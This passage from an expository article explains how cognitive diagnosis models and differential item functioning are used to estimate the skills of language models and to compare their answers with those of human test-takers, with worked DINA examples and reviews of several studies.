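Coding the reasoning cannot establish that the stated argument caused the answer. Boye and Moëll mention that the models that gave the divisibility argument may have relied on it, or may have recalled that the puzzle has a solution and added a reason. The same doubt applies to valid solutions, since a model can recall an answer and then write a good proof of it.

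To find out, the tester can treat the stated argument like a malrule and use it to predict the model's answer to a new item. Suppose the numbers for the cube are 1 to 11 and 300. They add up to 366, so each face would have to add up to 122. Because 122 is a whole number, a model using the divisibility argument would answer "possible". But any face that includes the edge numbered 300 already exceeds 122, so the correct answer is "impossible". A model that repeatedly answers "possible" on items like this, and gives the same reason, is probably using the argument it states. If it answers "impossible", it must have considered something that its first solution left out.

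## Estimating which skills a model has mastered

Checking one argument that a solver states takes several new test items, and the solver also relies on many other skills. Cognitive diagnosis models are statistical models that estimate many skills at once from a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers. They don't require anyone to read solutions, so researchers can apply them to the published results of thousands of language models.

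### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

Researchers first decide which skills each item requires and record this in a Q-matrix, a table of zeros and ones. Tatsuoka, who had earlier counted the right answers that wrong rules produce, introduced it in 1983. This small example has three items and two skills:

| Item | Answer | Subtract fractions | Borrow from the whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 − 1/5 | 3/5 | 1 | 0 |
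| Write 3 1/5 as 2 and how many fifths? | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 1/5 − 1 3/5 | 1 3/5 | 1 | 1 |

DINA, a standard cognitive diagnosis model, assumes that a solver needs all of an item's skills together. Someone who lacks one of them may still guess the answer, and someone who has them all may still slip. The chance of a right answer is

*P* = η × (1 − *s*) + (1 − η) × *g*

where *s* is the item's slip probability, *g* is its guess probability, and η is 1 if the test-taker has mastered every required skill and 0 otherwise.

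Suppose that *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2 for every item, and that a pupil gets the first item right and the other two wrong. If the pupil can subtract fractions but not borrow, the right answer had a probability of 0.9 and each wrong answer a probability of 0.8. The table repeats this calculation for the other skill profiles. If all four profiles were equally likely beforehand, dividing each result by their sum, 0.729, gives the probability of the profile:

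| Skills mastered | Probability of these answers | Probability of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 18% |
| Subtracting only | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 | 79% |
| Borrowing only | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 2% |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |

A pupil who got only the second item right would have the same total score but would most likely have mastered only borrowing, again with a probability of 79 percent.

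Item response theory usually gives each test-taker a single ability score instead. The Rasch model, which developers of concept inventories use, is an item response model based on θ − *b*, ability minus difficulty. A common extension multiplies this difference by the item's discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The Rasch model uses the same *a* for every item, and its ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers, so the two pupils would get the same estimate.

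*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 5,000 language models in which a single factor explained 79 percent of the variation in benchmark results. One score is therefore quite useful for ranking models, and a skill profile is worth estimating only if it captures some of the remaining variation.

### Skill profiles of language models

The Q-matrix is the expensive part. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, had experts write three questions on each of 70 financial concepts, then used them to diagnose 30 models. Few teams could afford to do this for thousands of items. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, therefore left most of the labelling to software, as did Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, and the SkillEval team:

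| Study | Models | Items | Skills | How items got their skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xu and Gu, March | 2,765 | 903 of the hardest problems in MATH | 28 | Software grouped similar problems, then adjusted the matrix to fit the models' answers |
| *Beyond Scores*, April | 41 | Three mathematics benchmarks | 35 | A language model labelled them, and experts checked a tenth |
| SkillEval, October | 3,811 | 9,523 from five benchmarks | 100 | GPT-4o-mini labelled them, and software merged similar labels |

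Liu, Xu and Gu fitted the DINA model and adjusted the matrix that links problems to skills. Some of the adjustments were sensible. For example, one problem asks for the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The software had linked this problem only to finding the range of a function. Based on the language models' answers, it added solving equations, which the solution requires.

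The models' average probability of mastery was 50 percent for common divisors and 31 percent for modular arithmetic. Models based on Qwen had fairly similar probabilities across skills, while those based on DeepSeek averaged 58 percent on common divisors but only 20 percent on vector operations. Models' average mastery had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their plain accuracy, so any information the mastery estimates add must be in the differences between skills.

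Liu, Xu and Gu estimated something weaker than the word "mastery" suggests. A model with all the skills that an item required solved it only about half the time, and a model that lacked one solved it 15 percent of the time. The problems are not multiple choice, so the 15 percent can hardly be blind guessing. Models may have remembered some answers or found them by a method that the Q-matrix leaves out.

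With this much noise, a single answer is weak evidence of whether a model has mastered a skill. A wrong answer divides the odds of mastery by 8 (0.8/0.1) in the fractions example, but by less than 2 here. In the researchers' simulations with 1,000 items, 30 skills and a similar amount of noise, the method classified 98 percent of individual skills correctly but got the whole profile right for only about 61 percent of the simulated models.

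SkillEval uses a neural network in place of the DINA formula. It gives each model a mastery score between 0 and 1 for every skill, and a higher score can never lower the predicted chance of a right answer. An item need not require all its skills. On a puzzle about trading books, models with both skills were right 74 percent of the time and models with only one were right 22 or 33 percent of the time, depending on which skill they had, as DINA would predict. On another item, one skill could be enough. Models with only the first skill were right 97 percent of the time and models with only the second 42 percent, compared with 12 percent for models with neither.

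When Arda and colleagues retrained the network from different starting points, the models' scores on each skill correlated 0.96 on average between runs. For IRTNet, a competing method that describes each model by hundreds of unnamed abilities, the correlation was about zero, and it was at most 0.43 even after the researchers rotated one run's abilities to match another's as closely as possible. However, all the SkillEval runs used the same Q-matrix, so the 0.96 does not show that a second round of labelling would produce the same profiles.

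IRTNet was slightly better than SkillEval at predicting answers to unseen items, with an AUC of about 75 percent compared with 72 percent. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a method gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50 percent. SkillEval was better at predicting a model's total score on each benchmark.

### What the profiles add

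A method can predict a model's answers well from how hard each item is for models in general, without any information about that particular model. In a test on 200 new models, SkillEval assumed an average profile for each model and had an AUC of 68 percent before using any of the model's answers. After 7,618 answers, its AUC was 69 percent. The answers improved predictions of total scores more, reducing the average error from 9.5 to 4.2 points.

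The same doubt applies to *Beyond Scores*, which reports an AUC of 80 to 89 percent on unseen items from the same benchmark and 77 to 86 percent on other benchmarks. Item response theory with a single ability scored exactly 50 percent in that comparison. But Zhang, Gong and colleagues gave every unseen item the same difficulty, so the method had to predict the same chance of a correct answer for every item and could not have scored higher.

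The researchers also compared ability estimates between benchmarks. Nineteen of the 35 abilities had more than ten items in each benchmark, and for 14 of these the estimates correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not remove the effect of overall strength, and a model that is good at everything will score well on each ability in both benchmarks. For abilities with fewer than ten items, the estimates were often only weakly related to accuracy on those same items, so three questions per concept, as in the financial test, are probably too few.

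Arda and colleagues did remove the effect of overall strength. For each skill, they checked how well estimated mastery predicted a model's accuracy on new items once they had taken simpler scores into account:

| Scores taken into account | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.14 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.02 |

The skill labels account for only part of even the 0.35, because 0.22 remained when the researchers shuffled the labels within each benchmark. At least for this purpose, the 100 skills add almost nothing to a model's accuracy on each subtask as a source of information.

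### Whether a mastered skill means sound reasoning

All three analyses use only whether each answer is right. If a shortcut works on every item that requires a skill, a solver that uses it will appear to have mastered the skill. Benny would have appeared to have mastered decimals on any test that contained only multiplication. Adding more items on which the shortcut works would make the estimate more precise but not more valid.

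This is a realistic worry for language models. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) cites experiments on five mathematical tasks in which models relied mainly on similar cases from their training rather than the general rule, even when they wrote out their steps.

A tester can deal with it by adding items from the other designs and giving resistance to the shortcut its own column. The following Q-matrix is a proposal, and no study seems to have tried one like it:

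| Item | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer | Multiply | Resist multiplying without regard to the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many 1-litre bottles can four 2.5-litre containers fill? | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| How many can six 3.5-litre containers fill? | 21 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| How many 1-metre planks can Steve saw from four 2.5-metre planks? | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| How many can he saw from six 3.5-metre planks? | 18 | 21 | 1 | 1 |

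The second and fourth items are isomorphic variants, which guard against remembered answers. Suppose that a model can multiply and that we start with even odds on whether it resists the shortcut. Right answers about the bottles leave those odds unchanged, since both kinds of solver would give them. If the model then answers 10 and 21 for the planks, and the slip and guess probabilities are 10 and 5 percent, the probability that it resists the shortcut is

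(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.01

The column should cover other situations too, such as ropes and swimming records, or it will only measure what a model knows about planks. A column could also represent avoiding a particular malrule.

The proposal still has two gaps. DINA would mark an answer of 10 planks wrong without recording that it came from the shortcut, so the tester should also keep the answers themselves. DINA also has no profile for a solver that has learned to round down everywhere. Such a solver would get the planks right and the bottles wrong, and DINA would treat its answers as slips and lucky guesses. A third column for not rounding down when nothing goes to waste, with a 1 for each bottle item, would identify this solver.

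### Errors in the Q-matrix

A diagnosis depends on accurate links between items and skills. To check their links, Arda and colleagues showed 780 item-skill pairs to three people with master's degrees in engineering. By majority vote, the reviewers accepted 83.6 percent, so about one link in six was probably wrong. The check could not detect skills that an item requires but the matrix omits.

Skill names can also mislead. SkillEval's "Quadratic Formula" skill covers 451 items, and one example asks for the greatest value of (*a* + *b*)/*a* when *a* is between −6 and −2 and *b* is between 3 and 5. The answer is 1/2, from *a* = −6 and *b* = 3, and finding it doesn't require the quadratic formula. The engineers' approval does not cover this name, because they saw revised names.

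Zhang, Jin and Xue examined how much such errors matter for people. They had four language models write 2,000 Q-matrices for 11 fraction subtraction items and four skills, and compared these with an expert's matrix. The models agreed with the expert on 87.7 percent of entries on average when they wrote the whole matrix at once. Agreement was 80.9 percent when the researchers derived the matrix from skill labels that the models attached to their own solution steps.

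They then compared the matrices using answers from 536 people. One of the model-derived matrices fitted these answers about as well as the expert's did, though the two disagreed on 18 percent of the entries. Under a more flexible model related to DINA, the two matrices gave only 64 percent of the people the same skill profile. The diagnosis for more than a third of the people therefore depended on which matrix was used, and the fit to the data was too similar to decide between them. Two statistical checks also flagged the same three entries in the expert's matrix as possibly wrong.

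Collecting more answers cannot fix some faults in a matrix. None of the 2,000 matrices allowed DINA to identify all the skills, and neither did the expert's. In the expert's matrix, every item that required borrowing also required basic subtraction. Someone who could borrow but not subtract would therefore have the same chance of answering each item correctly as someone who could do neither, and DINA could not tell them apart. The proposed matrix for planks and bottles has a similar gap, because it cannot identify a solver that resists the shortcut but cannot multiply. This gap does no harm, because the shortcut is a concern only in solvers that can multiply.

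### Models as test-takers

These statistics normally treat test-takers as independent, but many language models are modified versions of a few base models, such as Llama and Qwen. If a base model has a quirk, hundreds of models built from it may share it, and software that adjusts the Q-matrix to fit their answers may wrongly represent the quirk as a link between skills.

Such links seem to vary between model families. Arda and colleagues looked for pairs of skills in which models that mastered the rarer skill usually mastered the more common one too. They repeated the search separately in five model families and compared the results. For any two families, only 9 to 31 percent of the pairs found in either family were found in both.

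The choice of models can also affect the results. In Liu, Xu and Gu's data, models based on Llama 2 averaged 28.5 percent accuracy, while those based on the newer Llama 3 averaged 12.1 percent. The researchers had dropped every model that scored below 5 percent, which may have removed most of the weak Llama 2 models and raised the average of the rest.

A tester cannot assume that an item is as difficult for models as it is for pupils. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national test. Models' answers also vary less than people's, and when nearly all models solve an item, their answers provide little information about how hard it is.

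### Items that behave differently for people and models

An item may favour either people or models even if both groups have the same average score. Test developers call this differential item functioning, which occurs when test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. They usually look for it between groups of people. For example, a wordy mathematics item may be unfair to pupils who are still learning the language.

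*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against evaluating AI with human tests, states the general requirement, known as measurement invariance:

*F*(answers | ability, group) = *F*(answers | ability)

Test-takers of equal ability must have the same distribution of answers, whatever group they belong to. The drone item in the relative motion test seems to violate this requirement, since GPT-5.2 failed it every time despite having a higher average score than the students.

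Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, ran the check on a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, took each test 20 times. For each item, the researchers fitted

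log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁*R* + β₂*G* + β₃*RG*

where *R* is the number of other items that the test-taker got right, and *G* is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If β₂ is not zero, the item favours one group at equal ability. If β₃ is not zero, the size of the advantage changes with ability. The researchers flagged an item if either effect was significant and large enough to matter.

Ten items were flagged on each test. Four of the chemistry items are shown here, with the raw percentages of correct answers. Over the whole test, the students averaged 71 percent and the chatbots 76 percent.

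| Item | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Change of mass in a reaction | 48% | 98% |
| Concentration after several changes to a solution | 43% | 92% |
| Diagram of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Gas volumes measured under the same conditions | 78% | 37% |

Two chemistry experts concluded that the chatbots avoided wrong options based on students' misconceptions, but had trouble with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The trouble with diagrams fits the errors that models made on concept inventories. The experts' other conclusions are less certain, because they knew which group each item favoured before they explained why, and they did not study the items that showed no difference. It is also doubtful that long calculations explain the chatbots' difficulties, since the chatbots had the advantage on the solution item, which also takes several steps.

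A second statistical method, which compares people and chatbots within bands of similar scores, gives the opposite direction from the regression for all 20 flagged items. Zeinfeld and colleagues consider this method too noisy, but noise would not reverse every result, so they probably swapped the labels in one of their tables. The percentages of right answers in chemistry support the regression's results.

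To test for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The regression then flagged nothing on the entrance exam and only a few items in chemistry, mostly ones that barely distinguished strong students from weak ones. This is reassuring about the method but not about the chatbots. The random students were independent of one another, while the chatbots' answers were repeated runs of six models. If two runs of a model have a correlation of ρ on an item, 120 runs are worth about

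120 / (1 + 19ρ)

independent test-takers. That is 11 if ρ is 0.5, and 6 if each model always repeats itself. A fairer control would copy the answers of six random students 20 times each.

The measure of ability is also a problem. Ten of the 22 chemistry items were flagged, so the "other items" meant to match people and chatbots by ability include many that favour one side. Developers often recalculate ability without the flagged items, but here that would leave only 12.

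An item's difficulty for the same models can also change with the language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares ten languages with English on MGSM, a set of translated grade-school problems. On average, 48.3 percent of the items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, even though translation leaves the mathematics unchanged.

A test developer who wants to compare total scores fairly would drop the items that favour people or models. A tester who wants to know how a model reasons should keep those items and study them first, because they are the most likely to show any difference between the model's method and a pupil's.
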